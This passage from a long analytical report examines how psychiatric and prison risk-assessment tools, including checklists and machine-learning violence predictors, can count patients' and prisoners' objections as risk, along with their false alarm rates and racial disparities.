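| Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), "uncooperativeness" | No | No | No |
| US nursing-home assessment (MDS 3.0), "rejection of care" | Partly | No | No |

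The BVC depends least on obedience. Nurses mark whether a patient is confused, irritable, boisterous, verbally threatening, physically threatening or attacking objects. A patient who calmly refuses every tablet scores zero. If she raises her voice, a nurse could mark her as irritable and boisterous, scoring two points. Under the guidelines in *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a score of one or two means moderate risk and calls for preventive measures.

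Scores on the Brøset Violence Checklist depend heavily on who is scoring. Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist*, acknowledge that the nurse has to judge whether someone counts as boisterous. *Prediction of Disruptive Behavior over Time from Changes in Patients' Global Functioning* cites only moderate agreement between raters, a kappa of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers also disagree on whether the checklist's six items are behaviours or symptoms. Abderhalden and colleagues call them all behaviours. *Self- and Other-Directed Aggressive Behavior and Safety Measures* counts confusion and irritability as features of illness and the rest as behaviours. *Prediction of Disruptive Behavior* also counts noisiness as a symptom, so the papers differ on whether a loud patient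 is showing a sign of illness.

On paper, the DASA is less likely to count dissent as risk than its item titles suggest. It has seven items, each worth one point. On the rating form by Daffern and Ogloff (2019), patients score for "unwillingness to follow directions" only if they become angry or aggressive when asked to keep to treatment or the ward's routine. "Negative attitudes" means antisocial and negative attitudes that may relate to violence, so a low opinion of the hospital shouldn't be enough. "Verbal threats" requires a definite intent to intimidate, and a raised voice alone doesn't qualify.

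A justified objection can score highly if it is made angrily. Suppose the woman snaps at the nurse who brings the tablet, accuses him of drugging her to keep her quiet, and gets angrier when he says the doctor can't come until morning. A nurse could give her a point each for irritability, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation and anger at a denied request. Those four points would put her in the form's high-risk band, although she has threatened nobody. Several items describe what a patient "tends" to do, but the ratings cover only the previous 24 hours, so the nurse may be basing them on a single argument.

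The definitions can also get lost. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, a review of tools for adolescents, lists the seven items by title, and someone working from such a list would reasonably take "unwillingness to follow directions" to mean disobedience. The version for young people adds four items, one of which is anxiety or fear, so a teenager who is frightened of the unit can get a point for that fear.

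The BPRS and PANSS rate the severity of a patient's symptoms, and both count uncooperativeness as one. Ventura, Lukoff and colleagues (1993), in *Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS)*, tell raters to base the BPRS item only on co-operation with the interview, so refusing a tablet doesn't count. But they also recognise that patients hide symptoms because they fear detention or more medication. A patient who argues, then answers most questions but holds something back out of such fear, rates as moderately severe on the item.

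The PANSS item is much broader. Lundbeck's copy of the scale, *Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS)*, defines uncooperativeness as active refusal to comply with the will of other people, including hospital staff and family. Patients who comply with resentment or sarcasm are rated mild, which covers the sulking and muttering that Goffman described. Patients who occasionally refuse to make their beds or attend a scheduled programme are rated moderate. Uncooperativeness often rises and falls with psychosis, for instance when a patient refuses everything because he thinks the staff are impostors. But the item has no exception for a patient who skips a group because it is useless to her, and if she gives in and attends, her total symptom score may fall.

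### Refusals that fit the resident's values

"Rejection of care", item E0800 in the US nursing-home assessment, comes closest to recording dissent fairly. CMS tells staff to ask residents who seem to be refusing care whether they mean to refuse, and then about their reasons and goals. Residents' preferences do not have to seem logical to the clinician. Staff should not code a refusal as rejection of care if they establish that it is an informed choice in line with the resident's values. In one of the manual's examples, a resident with heart failure declines physical therapy because walking leaves them too breathless and they don't expect to walk again. Their doctor has discussed it with them and agrees that the outlook is poor. Staff should code this as 0, "behavior not exhibited".

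In other examples, the manual codes a refusal as rejection of care even though the resident has a reason. One resident skips supper one day because the food causes diarrhoea, and says they know they need to eat but mind the diarrhoea more than losing weight. The manual counts this as rejection because it conflicts with the resident's stated goal of staying nourished, yet the resident is doing what the capacity standard calls weighing. Another resident wants to walk again but declines therapy for fear of falling, and that counts too. The exclusion therefore works best for people whose goals don't conflict. CMS would probably reply that the code is meant to prompt help, and staff who look into the diarrhoea may well find a cause.

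The push at bath time also falls under a separate item for physical behaviour towards others. For this item, CMS tells staff to code whether the behaviour happened, regardless of its meaning or cause. In the manual's example, a resident hits or scratches a nursing assistant who is trying to dress them on four mornings out of six, and the code records only how often this happens. That makes sense for counting injuries to staff, but a high count could result from a rough carer as easily as from an aggressive resident.

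The data that researchers receive on rejection of care don't include residents' reasons. ResDAC's *E0800 Rejection of Care*, which documents the item for data users, lists codes from 0 to 3 for how often it happened. The resident who skipped supper is coded 1, while the breathless resident with heart failure is coded 0, the same as someone who accepted everything. This keeps the resident with heart failure from looking like a problem, but it also hides the objection. A home where half the residents have sound reasons for refusing therapy would look like one where everybody is happy with it.

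### What predicting assault justifies

Items about anger and rule-breaking are usually defended on the grounds that they predict assault, whatever the patient's reasons, and there is some evidence for this. In *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Decision-Making in Forensic Psychiatry*, rule compliance was among the items that best predicted aggression, alongside hostility, impulsivity and coping skills. Insight into one's problems and use of medication, the two items most closely related to refusing a tablet, were poor predictors of physical aggression in the main diagnostic group. The defence is therefore reasonable for rule-breaking, at least among forensic patients, but it gives little support for treating a refused tablet or a lack of insight as a sign of danger. It also doesn't apply to the uncooperativeness items in the BPRS and PANSS, which are meant to measure illness.

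Even a useful predictor is usually wrong about the individual it flags. Abderhalden and colleagues warn that only about one in ten patients rated at moderate or high risk on their extended BVC would go on to attack someone. Staff may have prevented attacks by some of the other nine. *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,819 patients in Toronto and found that even the highest DASA scores preceded a violent incident on only about 5 per cent of occasions. The study counted verbal aggression as a violent incident, so the anger items may partly have predicted more shouting.

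Figures like these justify checking on a patient, moving others out of the way or bringing a second nurse. They don't show that her complaint is false, and a one-in-ten chance of an attack is a weak reason to inject someone by force. Abderhalden and colleagues gave nurses a list of possible responses that runs from conversation and a walk outdoors to seclusion, forced injection and physical restraint. A nurse can't choose among these from the score alone, because it doesn't record why the patient is angry. If she is angry because staff keep pressing her to take a tablet, the pressure may be adding to the risk of an assault, and the milder measures on the list include "reduction of demands".

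## Predicting violence on psychiatric wards

Nurses on a busy ward may not have time to fill in a checklist for every patient, so researchers have tried to calculate risk scores from the records that staff already keep. A patient's objections can affect these scores, even though the models do not optimise for compliance.

### From ward notes to a risk score

A developer first collects past records, which may be free-text notes or structured data such as diagnoses, medication and earlier incidents. The developer labels each record, usually by whether staff filed an incident report over the next day or the next few weeks. An algorithm finds patterns that distinguish the records followed by a report from the rest, and uses them to give new patients a score, often between 0 and 1. The developer or the hospital sets a threshold above which a score counts as a warning. Staff then have to act on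 the warning, which could mean anything from talking with the patient to locking them in a room.

*Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early demonstration of predicting violence from clinical notes at two Dutch institutions, an academic hospital in Utrecht and a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. The researchers collected notes that psychiatrists and nurses had written from four weeks before admission to 24 hours after it, for more than 3,000 admissions at each site. They trained the system to predict whether there would be at least one incident report in the rest of the first four weeks. Verbal threats and physical attacks counted, however minor, but self-harm and vandalism did not. One algorithm converted the notes into numbers that reflected the words, their order and their context, and a second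 used those numbers to make the prediction.

Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who became violent higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Menger and colleagues' method reached 0.797 in Utrecht and 0.764 in Rotterdam, about as good as existing checklists, and nurses had no extra forms to fill in. When the team tried each hospital's model on the other's patients, the AUC fell to 0.722 in Utrecht and 0.643 in Rotterdam. Local vocabulary may be part of the reason, since "colleague" was a warning word in Utrecht and "staff" was one in Rotterdam.

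In Utrecht, the model flagged 285 admissions, but staff had reported violence in only 97 of them. It missed 193 of the 290 admissions with a reported incident. Flagged patients were still about five times as likely as the others to be involved in an incident, so the notes do contain useful information. But when the researchers applied the Utrecht model in Rotterdam, it flagged 246 admissions and was right about only 33. Few teams have run that kind of test. *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence* reviewed eight studies and found only one that had checked its model on an independent group of patients.

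Menger and colleagues also listed the words most consistently associated with later violence. They include unsurprising words such as "aggressive", "angry" and "threatening", terms for what staff did, such as "emergency medication" and "seclusion room", and the words "offered" and "asks". Each association was weak, and the model did not simply count words. Still, a fair note about the woman on the locked ward might well record that the nurse offered her a tablet and that she asks to see the doctor. A doctor would learn from the note why she refused, but its wording might lead a model trained on such notes to give her a higher score.

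### Why most daily warnings are false alarms

Violence on any given day is rare, which makes daily predictions hard to get right. Suppose a model covers 1,000 patient-days, and staff report an incident on 30 of them (3 per cent). The model's sensitivity is 70 per cent, meaning it flags 70 per cent of the days with an incident. Its specificity is 80 per cent, meaning it leaves 80 per cent of the other 970 days unflagged.

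| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 194 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 776 | 785 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 warnings, 21 are correct (just under 10 per cent) and 194 are false positives. The warnings are still somewhat informative, because the chance of an incident is about 10 per cent on flagged days and about 1 per cent on other days.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more incidents. If sensitivity fell to 40 per cent and specificity rose to 95 per cent, the model would catch 12 incidents, miss 18 and raise about 49 false alarms, so one warning in five would be correct. Predicting over a longer period also increases the share of warnings that are correct. In Utrecht, about a third were correct, partly because they covered four weeks. About 9 per cent of admissions there involved reported violence. However, a warning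 about the next four weeks is less useful to a nurse than one about tonight.

### Trials of structured risk assessment

The best evidence that risk assessment can help comes from trials of checklists that nurses filled in themselves. In *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008), Abderhalden and colleagues tested their extended BVC on Swiss acute wards. On four wards chosen at random, nurses rated each new patient twice a day for the first three days. For patients with high scores, the researchers suggested that staff discuss preventive measures from a list. Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41 per cent, compared with 15 per cent on five control wards. Coercive measures fell by 27 per cent but rose by 10 per cent on the control wards. Coercion fell by 60 per cent on five other wards that had asked to use the checklist without being part of the random draw.

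The randomised wards used more coercive measures than the control wards before the trial, 2.40 per 100 patient-days compared with 1.09, and still used more during it, 1.75 compared with 1.20. Some of the improvement may therefore have been a return to their usual rate after a few bad months.

Van de Sande and colleagues ran a second trial on four acute wards in Rotterdam, reported in *Aggression and seclusion on acute psychiatric wards* (2011). On two of the wards, nurses used the BVC and another short scale every day, and longer scales once a week. Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on those wards, but rose slightly on the other two, from 3.5 to 3.9. Patients on the assessment wards also spent much less time in seclusion, but the number of patients secluded and the number of seclusions did not fall significantly. The researchers suggested that daily ratings helped staff notice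 when a secluded patient had calmed down. If so, patients benefited because the ratings recorded improvement as well as risk. But the nurses who filled in the scales also reported the incidents, and they knew which wards were expected to improve.

A later Dutch study, *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020), found no such benefit when it compared the 26 weeks before an acute ward introduced risk assessment with 26 weeks afterwards. Aggression did not fall, and time in seclusion rose by more than 10 hours on average. Nurses felt more stressed and spent more time on administration and less with patients. A before-and-after comparison on one ward is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it shows that risk assessment does not always bring these benefits.

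None of these studies tested machine learning. In the Swiss trial, nurses had to look closely at each patient twice a day, and the form reminded them of milder measures they could try. The researchers could not separate the effect of the score from that of the closer attention or of staff talking about a difficult patient. Calculating the score automatically would save nurses time, but might remove the part of the procedure that worked.

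The Oxford psychiatrist Seena Fazel is more hopeful about prediction. In *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry* (2026), a conference abstract, Fazel describes findings for new models of violence in people with mental illness as promising and says that clinical guidelines could include the models. Fazel's suggested uses for reliable estimates include closer follow-up, continuity of care and safety planning with the patient. These are mostly forms of help, so a false positive would usually do less harm than if staff responded with an injection. Fazel says that researchers still need to study whether and how the models improve decisions.

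### A Dutch pilot

Carboni (2024), in *Broken glass in the clinic*, describes how a Dutch psychiatric hospital tried to replace the BVC with an algorithm. The pilot ran for three months in two acute clinics, where Carboni observed staff for 50 hours, much of that time in the nurses' stations. The hospital's managers had chosen to predict violence mainly because its data science department already had access to a similar model. The department retrained that model to predict violence in the next 24 hours.

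The algorithm was trained on reports of violent incidents, which nurses were supposed to file through an online portal but rarely did. The data scientist complained that the algorithm would find words such as "throwing" or "hit" in the notes with no matching incident report. By contrast, when the researchers in the Swiss trial searched 460 days of patient records, they found only five unreported incidents, all minor. A developer therefore cannot assume that incident reports are equally complete in different hospitals.

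Reports were missing partly because of how the nurses thought about violence. One nurse came back to the office after a new patient spat in his face, said it was gross, and carried on with his paperwork. Another wondered whether a patient who hits a window is attacking an object or "just got a bit angry". Carboni argues that nurses kept their definition of violence narrow because they knew a wider one could lead to sedation, forced injections and isolation cells. The few reports they filed therefore reflected their judgement about which anger needed a response.

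The algorithm found words in nurses' notes that were associated with reported incidents. The words included "aggressive" and "angry", but also "offered", which Carboni thinks refers to medication, and "colleague". Nurses always took a colleague when they approached an aggressive patient, so a precaution taken by staff could raise the patient's score. All four words are also on Menger and colleagues' list for Utrecht.

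Each morning the clinics received a spreadsheet that ranked their patients by risk, with scores above 0.5 counting as a warning. Over the three months, the algorithm flagged more than 500 patient-days on which nurses had scored the patient below 3 on the BVC. The checklist's developers recommend making plans to handle an attack once the score reaches 3. It is unclear how many of these warnings were false alarms, because they were compared with the nurses' ratings and not with what the patients went on to do. But the data scientist worried much more about missing a violent patient than about flagging a peaceful one, and people with those priorities tend to accept many false alarms.

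Staff almost entirely ignored the scores. They did not use them to make decisions at handovers, and they assumed the algorithm was wrong whenever its scores differed from their own judgement. One nurse suspected that it was picking up the word "aggressive" from sentences that said "not aggressive". He also pointed out that the patient ranked first that day had asked to be isolated from the group, a request the nurse thought had "nothing to do with violence". Carboni did not investigate why the algorithm had ranked this patient first. If the request was the reason, the algorithm had treated a patient's stated wish as a sign of risk, which is close to what critics of such systems fear.

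Nurses also used their own judgement when filling in the BVC. One patient would sometimes kick a door or throw an ashtray on the floor, and over a shift these acts added up to a 6, the highest possible score. The protocol required isolation for a 6. A nurse told an evaluation meeting that the behaviour had been "more of a rebellion than aggressivity", so the team had gone back and changed the score. They still gave the patient medication, but changing the score may have spared the patient isolation.

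These nurses behaved differently from the staff Goffman described. Once, a woman in an isolation cell said she didn't want or need her pills, then threw a cup of water at the floor and soaked a nurse's foot. The psychiatrist still thought she was much calmer, and staff discussed moving her back to the ward the next day. This counts against the claim that institutions record resistance as a trait, at least on wards where nurses know their patients. But the clinics also relied on temporary workers who did not know the patients, and nurses admitted they sometimes used BVC scores when they were busy and short of staff. An algorithm's score might get more attention in the same conditions.

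*Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024), a published version of the study, concludes that staff can hardly use such predictions without also taking on punitive attitudes towards patients. The pilot supports this only in part. The algorithm flagged many people whom nurses would have left alone, but Carboni describes no patient whom staff sedated or isolated because of its score. Nurses and psychiatrists also disliked using isolation cells, and earlier warnings might have helped them phase out the practice. The punitive outcome is a prediction about what would happen if staff trusted the scores and responded as they usually do.

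### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms are more common for some groups of patients than for others. The preprint *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* tests a model on structured records from 17,703 patients at a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. The model had an AUC of 0.812, slightly better than Menger and colleagues' results. Its false positive rate, meaning the share of incident-free observation days on which it predicted aggression, was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, men, people whom police had brought to the emergency department, and people in unstable or supportive housing. Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of any combination of ethnicity and gender.

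Part of such a gap has an innocent statistical explanation. A model will tend to give higher scores to members of a group with more recorded incidents, and a single threshold will then flag more of that group's peaceful members too. This can happen even if a given score means the same level of risk in both groups. But it doesn't explain why one group has more recorded incidents, and it doesn't lessen the harm to a peaceful patient whom staff treat as dangerous.

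Nurses at the same hospital made similar errors without a model. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared nurses' DASA ratings with later incidents for 7,424 patients. Psychiatric News' *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024) reports that the ratings matched what happened in 76 per cent of cases, most of which were low ratings followed by a stay without violence. Accuracy was much lower for Black patients, people who arrived with police and those in supported or unstable housing. After adjustment for other factors, people who arrived with police were twice as likely as those who admitted themselves to get a high rating and then not be violent.

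Diagnosis mattered even more. Patients with bipolar disorder, a neurodevelopmental disorder or a neurocognitive disorder such as dementia were about three times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk as those with depression or anxiety. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues concluded that police admission, housing and severe illness were the main drivers of the racial gap in ratings, so telling nurses to ignore race could leave most of that gap in place.

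The police finding is the most relevant to dissent. People who refuse to go to hospital are presumably more likely to arrive with police, though many arrive that way for other reasons, including violence. A patient who objected to admission on Monday could therefore be more likely to set off a false alarm for the rest of the stay, even if every later request was polite. Neither Toronto study tested this directly.

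Both studies also treat incident reports as accurate. If staff are quicker to report a Black man than a White woman for shouting, some of the model's apparently correct predictions about Black men only predict how staff will react. Comparing false positive rates cannot detect this, because those reports count as real incidents, so the true gap in false positive rates could be larger than the measured one.

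### Early-warning systems

Some newer models try to predict a wider range of harm. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, an early-warning system built at an Ontario hospital that treats forensic and other psychiatric patients. PRIME uses up to seven days of a patient's records to predict whether staff will log an adverse event, such as violence, self-harm or a suicide attempt, in the next 24 hours. The records include demographic details, diagnoses, medication, vital signs, sleep, meals and earlier incidents.

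On data from 2024, PRIME had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the DASA. That comparison favours PRIME, because the target included self-harm and the DASA predicts only aggression. PRIME also missed about 70 per cent of the recorded events. Among Black patients it missed 84 per cent and its AUC was 0.69, though these estimates are uncertain because only 73 of the 900 patients in the 2024 test were Black. The Toronto model, by contrast, raised too many alarms about Black patients. A model that ranks people badly may make both errors, flagging the wrong patients and missing the ones it should flag.

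The developers trained PRIME on the true history of earlier events, but in use the model takes its own prediction for one day as an input for the next. A false alarm on Monday could therefore raise a patient's score on Tuesday, even if the patient had done nothing on either day. This would be a small version of looping inside the software, although a run of quiet days in the other records might cancel it out.

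Dolatabadi and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no mental health service was using a machine-learning alert of this kind, and they plan to pilot PRIME next. The Dutch clinics had only piloted one by then. Most of the evidence about these models therefore comes from old records, where a wrong prediction affected no one.

### When the target is coercion

Other models predict what the institution will do to a patient. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025) describes a Dutch model that uses clinical notes and known risk factors to predict who will enter compulsory care. It found just over half of the cases 60 days in advance, and about nine in ten of its warnings were correct. The strongest predictor was an earlier period of compulsory care.

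Nine out of ten is far better than the one in ten in the base-rate example, but the two figures measure different things. Compulsory care is a decision others make about a patient, and predicting it accurately doesn't show that it was justified. Suppose doctors once detained the woman on the locked ward because they mistook her objections for illness. That detention would raise her score, and if they made the same mistake again, the model's prediction would count as correct.

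The developers want to use the warnings to offer help early enough to make compulsory care unnecessary. Two months' notice could be valuable for someone who is becoming ill and would welcome a visit. But if the person turns the help down and staff record only the refusal, the notes may contain more evidence for compulsory care than before the offer.

Earlier research suggested that coercion is relatively easy to predict. *Predicting patient outcomes in psychiatric hospitals with routine data* covered 45,388 inpatient episodes at nine German hospitals. A model using information from admission predicted coercive treatment with an AUC of 0.83, while the AUC for predicting non-response to treatment was only 0.65. A hospital that chose its software by accuracy alone would pick the coercion model, although patients might gain more from knowing whether their treatment was likely to work.

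Some predictors of coercion also have little to do with how a patient behaves. *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry*, a Swiss study of more than 25,000 admissions, found that compulsory admission could be roughly predicted from three pieces of information: aggressive behaviour, the main diagnosis and who had referred the patient. In *Association between short-term structured risk assessment outcomes and seclusion*, Van de Sande, Noorthoorn and colleagues (2013) found that non-Western descent, male sex and being under 35 were associated with seclusion on Dutch wards, although patients' current condition and behaviour explained most of the differences. A model trained to predict seclusion from such records could be accurate partly because it had learned which patients staff tend to seclude.

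## Risk scoring in prisons

Suppose a prisoner refuses to go back to his cell until a manager explains why the prison cancelled his family's visit. He threatens nobody, and after an hour he gives up and goes in. An officer charges him with disobeying an order. The charge would affect his risk score in some prison systems but not in others, because they count different things.

| Tool | Where | Conduct in prison that it counts | What it affects |
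|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Prisons Estimator | England and Wales | Assaults | Security category, support, supervision |
| Additive Classification Tool | Pennsylvania | Misconduct reports | Custody level |
| PATTERN | US federal prisons | Incident reports, programmes completed, refusal to pay debts | Credits towards early release |
| Offender Assessment System (OASys) | England and Wales | An assessor's ratings of attitudes, temper and thinking | Sentence plans, type of prison, parole |

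### A score that counts only assaults

The charge would not change the man's score on the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) built to estimate how many violent incidents each prisoner will be involved in over the next year. The official record, HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator* (2025), lists eight inputs. One is age, and the rest cover time in custody and the number, frequency and recency of the person's recorded assaults there. The inputs do not include complaints, refused orders, refused programmes or staff's written notes.

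An estimate of 2 means that prisoners of a similar age and history were involved in an average of two incidents in the following year. Because the estimate is an average, 0.3 could mean that three in ten prisoners had one incident each or that one in ten had three. The model is an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of machine learning that fits a separate curve to each input, so developers can plot how the estimate changes with age or the number of past assaults. Staff see how much of a prisoner's estimate comes from age and how much from past violence. They also see a warning if the person is new to custody or has a serious assault on record, because the estimate is then less reliable.

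HMPPS trained the model on about 45,000 people who were in prison at the start of 2023 and stayed for at least 95 per cent of the year. HMPPS reports that the model did much better than a simple assault rate on data from 2019, but gives no figure. The training data leave out people who serve only a few months, although staff also use the tool to assess new arrivals, some of whom will leave within months. HMPPS says it evaluated this exclusion.

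The estimate also feeds into the Categorisation tool, which recommends how secure a prison someone should be in. Staff used that tool for about 50,000 first decisions and 83,000 later reviews in the year to November 2024. Staff make each decision, and HMPPS tells them never to rely on the estimate alone.

The Estimator shows that an AI system trained on an institution's records need not turn objections into risk. A prisoner who filed daily complaints and refused every course would get the same estimate as one who never objected, if they had the same age, time served and assault record. On the Dutch wards, by contrast, a model picked up words such as "offered" and "asks" from nurses' notes. HMPPS says it deliberately prioritised interpretability and fairness over predictive performance, so the narrow list of inputs was a choice other developers could also make.

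Objections can still affect the estimate if staff record them as assaults. If officers drag the man back to his cell and his elbow hits one of them, someone has to decide whether to log an assault on staff, an accident or nothing. HMPPS's record uses both "involved in" violence and perpetrating it, so it is not entirely clear how a man who fought back would count. If officers log some prisoners' struggles more readily than others', those prisoners will get higher estimates, and later entries in the same records will seem to confirm them, as with incident reports on psychiatric wards.

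The published bias tests don't rule this out. HMPPS checked that the estimate doesn't depend directly on any protected characteristic except age, that people of similar age and history get similar estimates, and that no other input is an unjustified stand-in for a protected characteristic. The first two tests rely on the recorded history being accurate. The third might pick up biased recording, depending on how HMPPS ran it, but Prison Reform Trust (2025), a British charity, points out that readers can't check the result because the analysis is unpublished.

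The Categorisation tool has much broader inputs than the Estimator, and the Prison Reform Trust says they include unspecified law-enforcement data. Black, Asian and minority ethnic men and Muslim men are over-represented in prison, and even more so in the higher security categories. This disparity rose slightly during the tool's pilot. The prison service's own equality assessment found that the tool did not seem to have caused the rise, but had not reduced the disparity either. The charity asks whether the disparity originates in security intelligence that prisoners cannot effectively challenge. If so, a prisoner could have a modest violence estimate and still have an allegation against him that he has never seen.

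Officials have also described the Estimator's purpose in different ways. HMPPS's record, published in April 2025, mentions support and wellbeing sessions, and says staff take no punitive decision based solely on an estimate. Three months later, the government promised in a Ministry of Justice press release, *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, to identify dangerous prisoners and put them under tighter supervision. These descriptions could both be true, but a prisoner wrongly rated high-risk who is moved to a stricter prison may lose visits and work. He may also meet more violence there, and any fight he gets into would raise his next estimate.

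### Disobeying an order in Pennsylvania and New York

Staff in Pennsylvania's prisons use the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool to add up points for factors such as the offence, criminal history, past escapes and behaviour in prison, and the total suggests a custody level. At a later review, a charge for disobeying an order could count against a prisoner even if he hurt nobody. The tool is closer to a points form than to modern machine learning, but developers could easily use its records to train a newer system.

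In 2022, the geographer Vanessa Massaro and three colleagues analysed Pennsylvania's records on more than 140,000 prisoners. They found racial bias in the custody classifications, as well as errors and gaps in the data, and argued that the state had designed the classification tool more to control prisoners than to rehabilitate them. Custody level affects which programmes a person can attend and how closely officers watch them, so a high classification can lead to more misconduct reports and fewer completed courses. Both can count against the prisoner at a parole hearing.

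How closely a misconduct report reflects the prisoner's behaviour depends on the charge. An officer who reports a weapon normally has to produce one. When the charge is disobeying an order, the only evidence is often the officer's word. The officer has also decided whether to give the order, how long to wait for the prisoner to obey, and whether to report a refusal.

In 2016, The New York Times tested whether this discretion matters, using nearly 60,000 disciplinary cases from New York's state prisons. Black prisoners were about 30 per cent more likely than White prisoners to receive a disciplinary ticket. The gap was often widest for charges that gave officers discretion, such as disobeying a direct order, and often smaller for those that needed physical evidence, such as possessing contraband. The gap remained after the reporters accounted for state officials' suggestion that Black prisoners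 were younger and more often in prison for violence. The state's inspector general later found a gap of about 22 per cent for 2015 to 2020.

That pattern is hard to explain by behaviour alone, although people who expect unfair treatment may argue with officers more. Women's prisons show a similar problem with minor charges. In 2018, reporters from NPR and Northwestern University's journalism school found that prisons in many American states disciplined women for small infractions, including disobedience and disrespect, two or three times as often as men.

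These investigations counted charges and could not show how many of the refusals were justified. They do show that a model trained on charges of "disobeying an order" would learn partly how officers use their discretion. A developer could reduce the problem by leaving out discretionary charges, as HMPPS in effect did, but would lose any warning of violence they contain, because some prisoners who constantly defy officers later hit someone.

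### PATTERN and the price of refusing

American federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to predict whether people will reoffend after release. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. The items include age, criminal history, past violence and escapes, education and drug treatment. They also cover incident reports, the time since the last one, how many programmes and work programmes the person has completed, and whether they have refused to pay money they owe, such as compensation to a victim.

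The man who wouldn't go back to his cell could therefore get a higher score for one incident report. About 61 per cent of the people in the latest official study had no incident reports at their last assessment, so a single report would put him in the minority. Federal rules also make it an offence to refuse work or a programme assignment. Someone who turns down a compulsory course because he thinks it is useless could score higher both for the incident report and for not completing the course.

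The score affects how soon people go home. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they successfully take part in approved programmes or activities. They earn another five if both their general and violent scores are in the minimum or low range and their risk has not risen over two assessments. Over 360 days, the extra credit raises the total from 120 days to 180. On the men's general scale, 39 points is low risk and 40 is medium, so a one-point difference can reduce a man's credit by 60 days a year.

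That study, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. The tool's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, similar to those of the models built on Dutch ward notes. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of the same kind, but it is not an independent check because Labrecque and Hester were the paid consultants on the official study.

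The designers of PATTERN wanted people to be able to lower their scores by their own efforts, which is the best defence of counting conduct. Prisoners could do little to lower a score based only on age and past crimes, which would fall mainly as they got older. Among men, the average general score fell from 43.0 at the first assessment to 36.6 at the last, moving from medium to low risk. Ageing did not account for all of this drop. People whose risk level fell also had the lowest reoffending rates, followed by those whose level stayed the same. However, people who were already determined to stay out of trouble would probably also finish courses and avoid disciplinary reports, so these results don't show that obedience made anyone less likely to reoffend.

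PATTERN also overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people. People in these groups were less likely to reoffend than White people with the same general score. Earlier reviews found the same thing. The Justice Department has moved the cut-off points between risk levels, which reduced the effect on who counts as low risk but did not remove the overprediction.

Biased incident reports are one possible cause. If officers write up Black prisoners more readily for the same conduct, PATTERN would overpredict their risk because those reports add points to their scores. But criminal history and education could produce the same result, and the National Institute of Justice does not trace the gap to particular items. This kind of error is easier to detect in PATTERN than in the Estimator because police, not prison officers, record most of the outcomes that PATTERN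 predicts.

The study defined general reoffending as any new arrest, except for minor traffic offences, or any return to federal custody. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true overprediction is larger than the study measured. The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure new convictions instead, which might reduce the gap. Some people returned to custody presumably broke the conditions of their supervision without committing a new crime, so PATTERN may partly predict non-compliance.

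Congress required an annual public review of PATTERN, and the first one found mistakes in how the tool scored and coded items. The Justice Department rebuilt it and adopted the corrected version in April 2022. Prisoners had already been given the earlier scores, but outsiders can read about the mistakes, whereas the Estimator's bias analysis is unpublished.

### OASys and the prisoner's attitude

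OASys goes further than PATTERN because an assessor rates what the prisoner seems to think. Officials introduced it across prisons and probation in England and Wales in the early 2000s. The assessor, usually a prison or probation officer, reviews the offence and 11 areas of the person's life, including housing, relationships, drugs, thinking and behaviour, and attitudes. One of its calculators predicts reoffending mainly from age, sex and criminal record. Others add the assessor's ratings, including those for temper control, attitudes and whether the person is receiving or awaiting psychiatric treatment.

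If the assessor hears about the cell door, they might record the man's hour of protest under "attitudes" as hostility to authority, or under "temper control" if he shouted. A careful assessor could also note that the prison had cancelled his visit without explanation. That note would help a parole panel, but it wouldn't change the score from a calculator that uses only the ratings.

Sources disagree about whether OASys is AI. Statewatch's *UK*, an investigation by a civil liberties group, says that the system uses machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate by McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), calls it a statistical assessment framework that contains no AI. The answer depends largely on whether a fitted statistical formula counts as machine learning. The label makes little difference to a prisoner with a bad attitude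 rating, since even a simple weighted sum can turn an assessor's opinion into a risk score.

Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025, and the database held more than seven million scores. An official evaluation that Statewatch quotes found that the scores predicted reoffending less accurately for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity people than for White people. This differs from PATTERN's overprediction, because an inaccurate score can be too low as well as too high. But the same evaluation found that people in general reoffended significantly less than OASys predicted.

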